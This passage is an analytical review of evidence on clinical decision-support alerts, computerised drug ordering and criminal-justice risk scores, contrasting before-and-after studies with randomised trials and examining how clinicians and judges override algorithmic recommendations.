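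A review by Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2021), *Effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcome*, combined five studies of alerts with care instructions and found a pooled odds ratio for death of 0.86 (interval 0.75 to 0.99). Four were not randomised. The fifth was a randomised roll-out at five British hospitals, which supplied 24,059 of the 30,791 patients and found no change in mortality. The pooled figure is still favourable because the usual pooling method gives small studies much more weight than their size alone would when results vary widely, as they did here. The three studies of deaths in hospital, all non-randomised, had a pooled odds ratio of 0.80 (interval 0.65 to 0.98) from only 6,324 patients.

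### How an alert can lower mortality on paper

Kidney alerts can produce the same counting error as sepsis alerts. Suppose doctors at a hospital record kidney injury in 100 patients a year, of whom 30 die. If an alert leads them to record another 50 patients with milder injury, of whom five die, recorded mortality falls from 30% to 23.3% even though the alert has saved nobody.

Patients without recorded kidney injury are not a reliable comparison group either. Suppose the hospital has 900 of them and 14 die (1.6%). The 50 newly recognised patients came from this group and were sicker than the rest. Without them, 9 of the remaining 850 die (1.1%). Mortality has fallen in both groups, although the same 44 of 1,000 patients have died.

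The Pittsburgh figures fit this pattern. HealthManagement.org's *AKI alerts associated with lower mortality, LOS* reports 20,035 cases of kidney injury before the alert and 44,477 after it, or 11.0% and 12.8% of all patients. If the share had stayed at 11.0%, there would have been about 6,300 fewer cases in the later period. If these extra cases were mild, with a mortality of 4.5%, well below the average for kidney injury, they would account for the whole fall in mortality from 10.2% to 9.4% among patients with kidney injury, and for the small fall among the other patients. Across all patients, the published percentages imply a mortality of about 2.46% before the alert and 2.43% after it, a difference no larger than the rounding error.

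This doesn't prove that a counting error occurred, since kidney injury may really have become more common. It also doesn't explain the adjusted odds ratio of 0.76. The adjustment made the benefit look much larger than the raw figures did, which means the later patients appeared sicker in their records. The adjustment was right if they really were sicker, but if doctors had only begun to record more of their patients' illnesses, it created a benefit that didn't exist.

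The error can affect any study that counts deaths only among recognised cases, if the alert influences which cases are recognised. Before-and-after studies based on doctors' diagnoses are the most vulnerable. In a trial in Nanjing, described below, all the patients had kidney injury by the blood-test rule, but doctors recorded it at discharge for 49.9% of those with an alert and 27.3% of those without. A before-and-after study that relied on such records would have found nearly twice as many cases once the alert was in use. Adding a comparison hospital doesn't solve the problem, because only the hospital with the alert starts to record more cases.

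The Birmingham and Brazilian researchers applied the blood-test rule to both periods, which is safer. But doctors who receive alerts may order more blood tests, which will find more small rises in creatinine. In Birmingham the number of cases hardly changed, while the share already at stage 3 when the rule first identified them fell from 8.9% to 5.0%. The matching removed most of this difference. In Brazil the share of patients with kidney injury was 10.2% before and 9.5% after, so the counting error is unlikely to explain the fall in deaths there.

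Randomising hospitals doesn't prevent bias if researchers count only recognised cases, because alerts can change which cases are recognised. *An Organizational-Level Program of Intervention for AKI* (Selby, Casula and colleagues, 2019) describes a British roll-out with this weakness. The recorded incidence of kidney injury rose when the programme began, and patients' stays became shorter, which may be partly because milder cases were added. Trials that randomise individual patients after the rule has identified them avoid this error, because the alert can't affect who is in the study. Counting deaths among all admitted patients also avoids it.

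### The randomised trials

Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist, led the first large trial, *Automated, electronic alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Shashaty and colleagues, 2015), at the University of Pennsylvania. When the rule identified a patient, chance decided whether the software would send a text page to the doctor and the ward pharmacist. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, reports that kidney function, dialysis and deaths did not differ between the 1,201 patients in the alert group and the 1,192 in the other. The odds ratio for death was 1.16 (interval 0.81 to 1.68), according to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* also reports no difference in the number of specialist consultations or of kidney-harming drugs prescribed, which would explain why the alerts did not improve patients'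 outcomes.

Wilson's team then tested a more insistent alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*). A pop-up with a link to a list of suitable tests appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's record. Prescribers could silence it for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis. For control patients, the software logged the alerts without showing them.

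The main outcome was dialysis, death or a worsening of the injury to a higher stage within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it (risk ratio 1.02, interval 0.93 to 1.13). Care changed only a little. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with the alert and 34.8% of those without it, and they consulted a kidney specialist equally often in both groups.

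The same doctors treated both groups, so the alerts could also have improved the care of the control patients. But if doctors were learning from the alerts, the effect should have changed over the 22 months of the trial, and it did not.

The next table lists the trials alongside the before-and-after studies. The studies counted deaths over different periods, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

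| Where | Design | Deaths without the alert | Deaths with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Before and after | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Southern England | Before and after | 27.5% | 21.7% |
| Birmingham | Before and after, matched | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Brazil | Before and after | 36.7% | 30.5% |
| Pennsylvania, 2015 | Randomised trial | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Connecticut and Rhode Island, 2021 | Randomised trial | 8.9% | 8.9% |
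| Nanjing, 2024 | Randomised trial | 17.7% | 19.9% |

Deaths fell in all four before-and-after studies and in none of the trials, but a single before-and-after study and a single trial may still be compatible. The death counts in the 2021 trial give an odds ratio of 1.00, with a standard error of 0.09 on the log scale. Pittsburgh's adjusted odds ratio of 0.76 differs from that by more than chance readily explains (z = 2.7), though chance could explain the gap between the trial and Pittsburgh's unadjusted odds ratio of 0.91 (z of about 1.0).

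Altobaishat, Abouzid and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcomes*, pooled the trials and found a risk ratio for death of 1.00 (interval 0.93 to 1.07) among 17,959 patients. Their list of trials includes the British roll-out, but the patient totals show that this figure excludes its 24,059 cases. The roll-out showed no change in deaths either, so including it would not have made the alerts look better.

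### Deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals

At the two non-teaching hospitals in the 2021 trial, patients with the alert died more often (59 of 379, or 15.6%) than patients without it (33 of 386, or 8.6%). The risk ratio was 1.82 (interval 1.22 to 2.72), or 1.58 after adjusting for differences between the patients. At the four teaching hospitals, the risk ratio was 0.89 (interval 0.74 to 1.06).

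Three facts suggest this was more than bad luck. In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of such patients at the non-teaching hospitals had died, the same share as in the control group, so the control group had not been unusually lucky. The difference between the two kinds of hospital has a z-score of 3.2. Wilson's team planned the comparison between hospitals before the alert was running at either non-teaching hospital.

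But Wilson and colleagues chose to split the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and some of those divisions can show a striking difference by chance. The planned test, which was only for whether the effect varied among the six, gave a p-value of 0.05. They also looked for a mechanism and found none. Extra fluids, medicines, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts didn't explain the deaths. They suggested that the pop-ups might distract doctors from more important work or push them into unnecessary treatment, but said it was premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status.

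A before-and-after study at either hospital could have detected a rise this large, but nobody had a strong reason to look for one because most people regarded an alert as harmless. The ethics boards had waived patients' consent because they considered the trial to carry minimal risk. The researchers later said this assumption had proved incorrect.

### Alerts with care instructions

Supporters of the alerts can reasonably reply that the first two trials each tested an alert that gave doctors the diagnosis but little direct advice, while many of the favourable studies combined an alert with instructions on what to do. Sutherland considered the evidence on this point clear and wrote that an alert must come with relevant recommendations.

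The Nanjing trial tested such a combination. The software texted doctors the creatinine result, instructions to stop unnecessary kidney-harming drugs and correct the patient's circulation, and the kidney specialists' telephone number. Doctors responded far more than in the American trials. They started intravenous fluids for 82.6% of patients with the alert and 61.8% without it. Anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys, were taken by 5.0% of patients with the alert and 11.0% without it.

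Patients with the alert did no better than those without it. Kidney function was similar in both groups, and 19.9% of patients with the alert died in hospital, compared with 17.7% of the others (difference 2.2 points, interval −1.1 to 5.4). One weakness is that Li and colleagues randomised 4,536 patients and then excluded more than half, mostly because the software had enrolled people who didn't qualify, but this probably did not hide a large benefit. The evaluation of the British roll-out, which also combined an alert with care instructions, found no effect on deaths either.

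*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 studies, six of them randomised. The pooled risk ratio for death was 0.96 (interval 0.89 to 1.03), and randomised and non-randomised studies did not differ significantly. Kidney alerts are therefore not proof that before-and-after studies always mislead about deaths, although some of those studies suggested large benefits that the trials didn't confirm.

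Randomised and non-randomised studies did differ on whether the injury got worse. Across the five studies that measured this, the risk ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.84 to 0.99), but the benefit came mainly from the non-randomised studies. In Birmingham, the share of patients who progressed to a higher stage fell from 18.4% to 14.8%. In the 2021 American trial, it was 15.9% with the alert and 15.5% without it.

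Chen and colleagues also found less progression in studies that added care instructions (risk ratio 0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93). This is weak evidence that the instructions helped, because only one of the five studies tested an alert alone. That study was a randomised trial, while two of the four with instructions were the before-and-after studies from Birmingham and Brazil, whose weaker designs may have exaggerated the benefit. The review also found more dialysis with alerts (risk ratio 1.16, interval 1.05 to 1.28), perhaps because doctors called in kidney specialists more often and the specialists started dialysis sooner.

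More specific advice may work better. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested alerts that named a potentially harmful drug the patient was taking, in 5,060 patients at four hospitals. MDedge reports that doctors stopped such drugs more often but that patients' outcomes did not change significantly overall. Bad outcomes linked to one class of drug, the proton-pump inhibitors that reduce stomach acid, fell by a relative 12%. The trial covered three classes, so this result needs confirmation.

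Earlier warnings haven't solved the problem so far either. *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial*, a news item from ACDIS, an association of medical-records specialists, describes a trial in which AI identified patients at risk and prompted a specialist's advice before the injury appeared. The researchers suggested that the recommended measures may not work that early. Doctors in the AI group were also less likely than those in the control group to follow the advice on drugs and fluids in full (41% against 68%).

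### Software for ordering drugs

With computerised order entry, doctors type their orders for drugs and tests instead of writing them on paper. The software can suggest doses and warn about allergies or dangerous drug combinations, which makes it a decision aid. It also changes who does what, and when, for every order in the hospital.

The best-known early evidence on computerised drug ordering is *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry and a Team Intervention on Prevention of Serious Medication Errors* (Bates, Leape and colleagues, 1998), from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Serious medication errors that reached patients fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days, after the hospital introduced its own ordering software. That figure comes from a before-and-after comparison. The randomised part of the study only compared wards that had the software with wards that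 had the software plus a team effort to prevent errors, although people often cite the study as a controlled test of the software.

Most medication errors do no harm, so reducing errors may not reduce injuries by much. In the same study, injuries from preventable errors fell by 17%, from 4.7 to 3.9 per 1,000 patient-days, a change that chance could easily explain. These figures are not enough to predict the software's effect on mortality.

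Seven years later, *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reported a higher death rate among 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. In the 13 months before the hospital installed the software, 39 of 1,394 died (2.8%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). The adjusted odds ratio for death after installation was 3.28 (confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

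The researchers gave a detailed account of how the change could have harmed very sick children:

- Staff used to write orders while a child was still on the way, so that drugs were ready on arrival. With the new system, they could not enter an order until the child had arrived and the hospital had registered them.
- An order that had taken a few seconds on paper now took one or two minutes, and it kept a doctor at the computer instead of the bedside.
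- The hospital moved its drugs to a central pharmacy at about the same time, so nurses could no longer take urgent ones from a supply in the intensive care unit.
- The whole hospital switched over in six days, before anyone had built ready-made sets of orders for intensive care.

Only some of these problems came from the software. The move to a central pharmacy was a separate decision, and a slower installation could have left time to prepare the order sets. Like other before-and-after comparisons, the study may also have picked up the effects of unrelated changes. The earlier period covered a full year, while the later one ran from autumn to early spring, when children have more severe chest infections. Adjusting for how sick the children were should have corrected for part of this difference, but perhaps not all of it.

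Seattle's children's hospital installed the same product a year later. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) compared the 13 months before installation with the 13 months after for all children in intensive care. Mortality was 4.2% before (52 of 1,232) and 3.5% after (45 of 1,301), with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.82 (interval 0.55 to 1.21). The difference between Seattle and Pittsburgh has a z of 4.1 on the test used in the earlier sections, so chance is a very poor explanation for it.

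Seattle's staff had prepared order sets for intensive care before the system went live, and the researchers attributed the better result to careful design and support. That explanation is plausible, but the two studies also covered different patients. Transferred children often arrive in urgent need of drugs, so a delay of a few minutes could matter far more to them than to the average child in intensive care.

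Longhurst, Parast and colleagues (2010), in *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, reported fewer deaths at a third hospital, the children's hospital at Stanford. The hospital introduced a locally modified commercial system in November 2007, together with electronic nursing records. Deaths fell from 1.01 to 0.72 per 100 discharges, and the adjusted fall was 20% (interval 0.8% to 40%). The researchers estimated that the system could have prevented 36 deaths in 18 months.

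That estimate is probably too high. Mortality had already begun to fall during the nearly seven-year period before the change. *Effect of a Rapid Response Team on Hospital-wide Mortality and Code Rates Outside the ICU* (Sharek, Parast and colleagues, 2007) had reported an 18% fall in mortality at the same hospital after it set up an emergency team in 2005. The ordering system could cut all deaths by a fifth only if faulty or slow orders had caused at least a fifth of them, and the Boston data don't suggest that they cause that many.

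The three hospitals reported a rise, no clear change and a fall in deaths. A manager who had read only one of these studies could have concluded that the software kills children, is harmless or saves lives. Each study may be roughly right about its own hospital, because each measured the combined effect of the software, the way staff installed it and everything else that changed at the time. None of them isolated the software's contribution. A randomised roll-out across many children's hospitals could have separated the software's average effect from local events, although it would still have needed careful records of how each hospital installed the software.

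### An alert that blocked orders

Doctors override most drug warnings, so some hospitals have tried warnings that are hard to override. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested one in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The warning covered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding. If a patient was already taking one of the drugs, the software blocked nearly all orders for the other.

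The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to work with or without the block. They counted an outcome as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The block did very well on this measure, which most studies of drug alerts use. The success rate was 57.2% with the block (111 of 194 alerts) and 13.5% without it (20 of 148 occasions).

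The trial nevertheless stopped early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed: the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. For some patients, taking both drugs is the best choice available, and a doctor can manage the risk by monitoring their blood closely.

Four delays don't show that the block did more harm than good. Clinicians facing the block dropped the order after 111 of 194 alerts. At the control group's rate, they would have dropped it after about 26, so the block prevented roughly 85 orders. Some of those orders would have led to bleeding, but the trial was too small to measure how many. The ten-minute measure could not have revealed the delays, because it counted every abandoned order as a success, even when the patient needed the drug.

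## Risk scores in sentencing and bail

It is harder to tell which overrides are mistakes in court than in medicine. Judges who override a risk score may have a goal that its designers left out, such as sparing a teenager from prison, whereas doctors who override a drug warning usually share its designers' goal of helping the patient recover.

American courts use risk scores at two main stages. After an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant may leave jail before trial, which may include paying money bail first. A pretrial score predicts whether the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. After a conviction, a sentencing score predicts recidivism, or new offending, which researchers usually measure as a new arrest or conviction. Both kinds of score come from police and court records, so they partly reflect where police look for crime.

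Most of the scores are simple checklists. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the checklist Virginia used for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies.

1. The state's sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which facts went with a new felony conviction within three years of their return to the community.
2. It gave each fact a number of points. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only nine.
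3. In each new case, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet and added up the points.
4. The commission chose a cut-off to pick out the quarter of offenders with the lowest scores. For these people, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended diversion, which meant probation instead of jail, or probation or a short jail term instead of prison.

The judge could find the score by looking through the worksheets, but they did not give the probability of a new offence. The judge could also ignore the box. A judge who jailed a low-risk offender did not have to explain why, because the ordinary sentence still counted as following the state's guidelines.

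### The favourable evidence

The scores predict misconduct, but only moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite one review that found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, and another that found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in the larger studies it covered. *Public safety assessment*, a study of 164,597 Kentucky cases, found that the pretrial tool of that name was about as accurate as the field generally expects.

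Virginia's risk score had an AUC of only 0.58, according to the *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the final version of the Virginia study. A machine-learning model that the researchers built with many more inputs reached just 0.59. They suspect the figures are low partly because the offenders were similar to one another. It is easier to rank a 70-year-old leaving prison and a 19-year-old drug offender by risk than to rank two 25-year-old thieves.

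The most influential argument for the scores was a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on past bail cases from New York City and estimated that, if it had made the decisions, it could have cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. Their main measure of "crime" was missed court dates, because New York law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of flight.

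Two reports on actual use were also encouraging. In 2002 the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit research body, evaluated Virginia's pilot programme and found that offenders with higher scores reoffended more often and that diverting those with low scores saved money. But judges had diverted some offenders before they had scores, so neither finding shows how much difference the scores made.

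The other report came from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which had sponsored the Public Safety Assessment. Six months after Kentucky adopted the tool in 2013, the foundation announced that crime among released defendants had fallen by about 15% while judges released slightly more people. The foundation had a stake in the result, and its evidence was a before-and-after comparison over a short period.

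### Virginia

Virginia introduced its risk score statewide in July 2002. The legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from prison to make room for violent ones, who were now serving longer terms.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, and Jennifer Doleac, an economist, first checked whether the score influenced judges by comparing offenders just above the cut-off with those just below it. Those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer, so the recommendation clearly had some influence.

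To measure the effect of the whole policy, the researchers compared about 64,600 felony cases from the two years before the score arrived and the two years after. They took the change among offenders who qualified for a score and subtracted the change among other felony offenders, who didn't. The appendix gives these results:

| | Before the score | Estimated effect of the score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
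| Sent to jail or prison | 79.1% | +1.0 points (−0.7 to 2.7) |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19.2% | +0.8 points (−0.2 to 1.8) |

The policy therefore achieved neither of its possible benefits. A fall in reoffending as large as the 24% gain in the New York simulation would have been 4.6 percentage points, and the interval excludes a fall of more than 0.2 points. The Virginia policy concerned sentencing and the New York simulation concerned bail, so this result doesn't refute the simulation, but it shows how far a real policy fell short of people's hopes.

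Diversion rose for people below the cut-off, yet the total number of people in jail stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac's explanation is that judges also read meaning into the absence of a recommendation. The state had intended the tool only to reduce sentences, but judges apparently became harsher with offenders who lacked a recommendation. Jail places shifted from people with low scores to people with high ones. If the scores had given judges much new information, this shift should have reduced reoffending.

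Judges followed only 44% of the recommendations to divert. The pattern of their overrides suggests that many were deliberate. In the appendix's comparison of offenders with the same score, guideline sentence and judge, those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders. Youth is one of the best predictors of new crime, and in Virginia it carried more points than a long prison record. But courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy because young people are less mature. A judge who shares that view will override the score in the cases where it has the most predictive information.

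The score still disadvantaged young offenders. Relative to older offenders, their chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences grew by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites this case to show that overrides can limit a tool's harms as well as its benefits.

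Other overrides are harder to defend. In the same comparison, Black offenders received sentences about 12% longer than other offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. But disparities grew in the courts where the score seemed to have the most influence.

The researchers also considered whether jail had cancelled out the benefit by making high-risk people more likely to reoffend. Their comparisons around the cut-off did not support this. People who went to jail or prison reoffended less over the following seven years, partly because they spent some of that time locked up.

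Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another study of Virginia, which reached a more favourable conclusion. Yi-Jen Ho analysed more than 50,000 convictions and concluded that following the tool's recommendations reduces reoffending. Among offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion, about 14% reoffended when the judge agreed and 26% when the judge jailed them instead. But judges chose whom to jail, and they may have noticed something worrying that the checklist left out. If so, the people they jailed would have reoffended more often whatever the sentence, and the figures could even mean that the judges' overrides were skilful.

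Stevenson and Doleac also analysed the courts that had taken part in the pilot and found results similar to those for the rest of the state, so the pilot courts were probably not unusually good at using the score. The 2002 evaluation was more favourable because it tested whether the score predicted reoffending and whether diversion was cheap. Both can be true even if the policy has no effect on crime or the number of people in jail.

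### Kentucky

Kentucky's judges could already see defendants' pretrial risk levels when the state changed its bail law in June 2011. The new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could override the recommendation.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the overall release rate rose by only 4 points, presumably in large part because many of the people released without bail would otherwise have paid it. Release would have risen by 37 points if judges had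 followed every recommendation, but the median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

Even the small change did not last. Stevenson told The Intercept that "judges were going back to their prior ways." More than half of the initial 13-point increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, so the foundation's newer tool, adopted in 2013, evidently did not restore it.

Stevenson found that missed court dates and new arrests before trial both increased after the law. Some increase is expected when more people are free, so this doesn't show that the scores made judges worse at choosing whom to release. But supporters had promised that better selection would offset the effects of releasing more people, and there was no sign of that in the data.

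White defendants benefited more from the law than Black defendants, mainly because judges in areas with more white defendants changed their practice more. When Stevenson accounted for regional trends, she found no effect on racial disparities in detention. But that adjustment leaves out the uneven response of judges across regions, which was part of how the law worked in practice.

### Recommendations as distinct from scores

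For most Kentucky judges, the new element in the 2011 law was the recommendation, although the law is sometimes described as introducing risk scores to the state. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. The method of calculating risk stayed the same between 2011 and 2013, and the recommendation covered only low- and moderate-risk cases, so high-risk cases could serve as a comparison group.

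Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% in the cases that the recommendation covered. Some of this rise could have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the law made them look. Albright estimated how often judges already used the scores by comparing cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Even before the law, judges' decisions differed across that line by an amount that suggests they used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation alone raised decisions not to set money bail by 30% to 40% among cases near the cut-off for high risk.

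Albright also looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. The share of lenient decisions in this group rose by about 15 percentage points, even though a judge hardly needs a score to see that these people are low risk.

The recommendations had a large effect even though the median judge overruled two-thirds of them. An earlier draft, Albright (2024), puts the overall increase in lenient decisions at 10 to 15 percentage points. If that was a rise of about 50%, judges had been lenient in 20–30% of these cases and were now lenient in 30–45%, so they still rejected the recommendation more often than not. The draft also found that Black defendants gained less from lenient recommendations than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because they tended to come before judges who responded less to the recommendations.

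Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge can point to official advice and share the blame with the people who wrote it. The other Virginia tool, for people convicted of sex offences, fits this account. It could recommend longer sentences but not shorter ones, yet after courts began using it, the chance of jail or prison for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them a second opinion to cite if a lenient sentence went wrong. This is only a plausible explanation for a surprising result, which rests on few cases.

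### Why the simulation promised more

In Kleinberg's simulation the algorithm made every decision, whereas judges in Virginia and Kentucky saw a risk score and then decided themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish how well an algorithm would decide alone from how well judges decide with its output, and both from how accurate the algorithm is. A score can predict more accurately than the average judge and still not improve decisions if judges follow it mostly in cases where they would have made the same decision without it.

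In the simulation, the algorithm and the judges also shared a single goal. That is too simple for sentencing, where judges are also legally supposed to consider blame and rehabilitation. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail young people. If so, some of the "errors" an algorithm could correct are choices judges would make again even with perfect information.

Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score and a judge releases 60 of them. Six of the 60 (10%) miss court or are arrested again. A naive simulation assumes the same rate for the other 40, which adds four cases. But the judge saw things that are missing from the file, such as how a defendant behaved in court or whether a relative offered to help. If the judge used that information well, the 40 detained defendants were riskier than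 their scores suggest, and more than four of them would have missed court or been arrested again.

Researchers can partly recover the missing outcomes if cases reach judges roughly at random. In the example, suppose more lenient colleagues release 80% of such defendants and see misconduct among 12% of those they release. The misconduct rate rises by two points for every 20-point increase in the release rate, so if the trend continues, releasing everyone would give a rate of 14%, or 14 of the 100 defendants. Six were among the 60 whom the first judge released, so the other eight were among the 40 in jail, twice as many as the naive method assumed. The extrapolation from 80% to 100% is the weakest step because there are no judges to observe in that range.

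Kleinberg's team also checked their result without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They started with people whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm choose some of them to jail until the share jailed matched that of a stricter judge, and counted misconduct among the rest. They knew the outcomes because all of these people had in fact gone free. The algorithm still did better than the strict judges. Missing outcomes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the simulation and practice, and judges' freedom to disagree with the algorithm probably explains more of it.

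### Whether overrides improve decisions

Judges and a risk score together could do better than either alone, even with a high override rate, if judges override the score when they know something important that it leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial score.

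They estimated the missing outcomes from differences between judges, much as in the example above. Then they compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Using the same release rate matters because a judge who overrides the algorithm simply to release more people will also see more misconduct, even if that judge is no worse at identifying which defendants are riskier.

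On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by overriding the algorithm at random.

The better judges had about the same experience and politics as the others and overrode the score about as often, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges seemed to be swayed by recent cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

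These results are evidence of mistakes only if the judges were trying to prevent misconduct. That assumption is safer for bail than for sentencing, because bail law gives judges few other legitimate purposes. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they analysed each age group separately, so leniency towards the young is probably not the main reason the judges did worse.

The study is consistent with the disappointing results from Kentucky and Virginia. It compares judges who have a score with the score alone, while the state studies compare judges before and after a policy. Judges in the city could be making better decisions than they would without the score and still be missing much of the improvement it could bring.

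### The randomised trial in Dane County

Neither state introduced its policy at random, but researchers ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges received a report from the Public Safety Assessment at the first hearings of randomly selected defendants, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). The tool adds up points for nine facts about the defendant to produce three risk scores. A fixed formula combines these with other information to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant in return for a signed promise.

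*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, analysed the early data and found that, on average, the risk-score report made no statistically significant difference to judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, found no improvement in the accuracy of those decisions. It counted a decision as accurate if the judge set cash bail for someone who would otherwise misbehave or released someone who would not.

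The trial therefore agrees with the state studies that giving judges a score does little to improve outcomes. It found a weaker effect on decisions than Kentucky's law had in its first months, but that law also carried the legislature's authority and made release without money bail the official default for most defendants. The trial was much smaller than the state datasets, so it can't exclude a modest effect.

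As in the kidney-alert trials, the same people decided cases with and without the aid, so the trial's design may have hidden part of any effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* used simulations based on the Dane County data to study how such design choices can change the measured effect.

Ben-Michael's team also estimated that the tool's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judges' decisions, whether or not the judges had the tool's help. That seems to conflict with the mid-Atlantic study. One reason may be that the tool was often stricter than the judges in Dane County. In 20.7% of the cases without a report, the judge accepted a signature bond and the tool would have recommended cash. Angelova and colleagues compared judges and algorithm at equal release rates, which removes the effect of a strict cut-off. A tool can rank defendants better than most judges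 do and still give worse advice because officials set the wrong cut-off. The Dane County estimate is also less certain than the trial's main result, because the trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, and the researchers had to allow for the missing outcomes of people who stayed in jail.

The same research group has since run a trial of the tool in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial to develop better scoring rules. The paper notes that a judge's decision to release someone doesn't always get them out of jail. For example, immigration officials may want to begin deportation proceedings, or the person may need detoxification first. Studies that count only judges' decisions can therefore overstate how much a score changes people's lives.

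### Who is responsible for the disappointing results

Supporters of the scores can argue that the policies failed because judges didn't use them, so the failure is weak evidence about the tools themselves. The evidence partly supports this argument. Kentucky's judges rejected most recommendations, and the judges in the mid-Atlantic city would mostly have done better to accept them. The final version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also concludes from simulations that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration.

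That last conclusion depends on what strict adherence means. The appendix tests four versions, which differ in the sentences they assign, such as whether low-risk offenders facing prison go free or spend a year in jail. All four shortened the average sentence, but the change in the share of offenders sent to jail or prison ranged from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 5. Strict adherence would also have treated young offenders much more harshly, which the judges had rejected on principle.

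The stronger objection is that both states adopted tools to advise judges, who kept the power to disagree and predictably used it. *Judging Risk* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations by the county's own pretrial staff up to 66% of the time, so judges don't resist only algorithms. Anyone estimating the effect of such a policy in advance should have included a realistic rate of overrides, because leaving it out made the forecast wrong however accurate the score was.

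If supporters are right that the tool ranks people well and judges waste the information, a state could train judges, require written reasons for overrides or take some decisions away from them. Kentucky tried the last option with a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme, which judges could not override, cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%, but missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

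## Dropout warnings in schools

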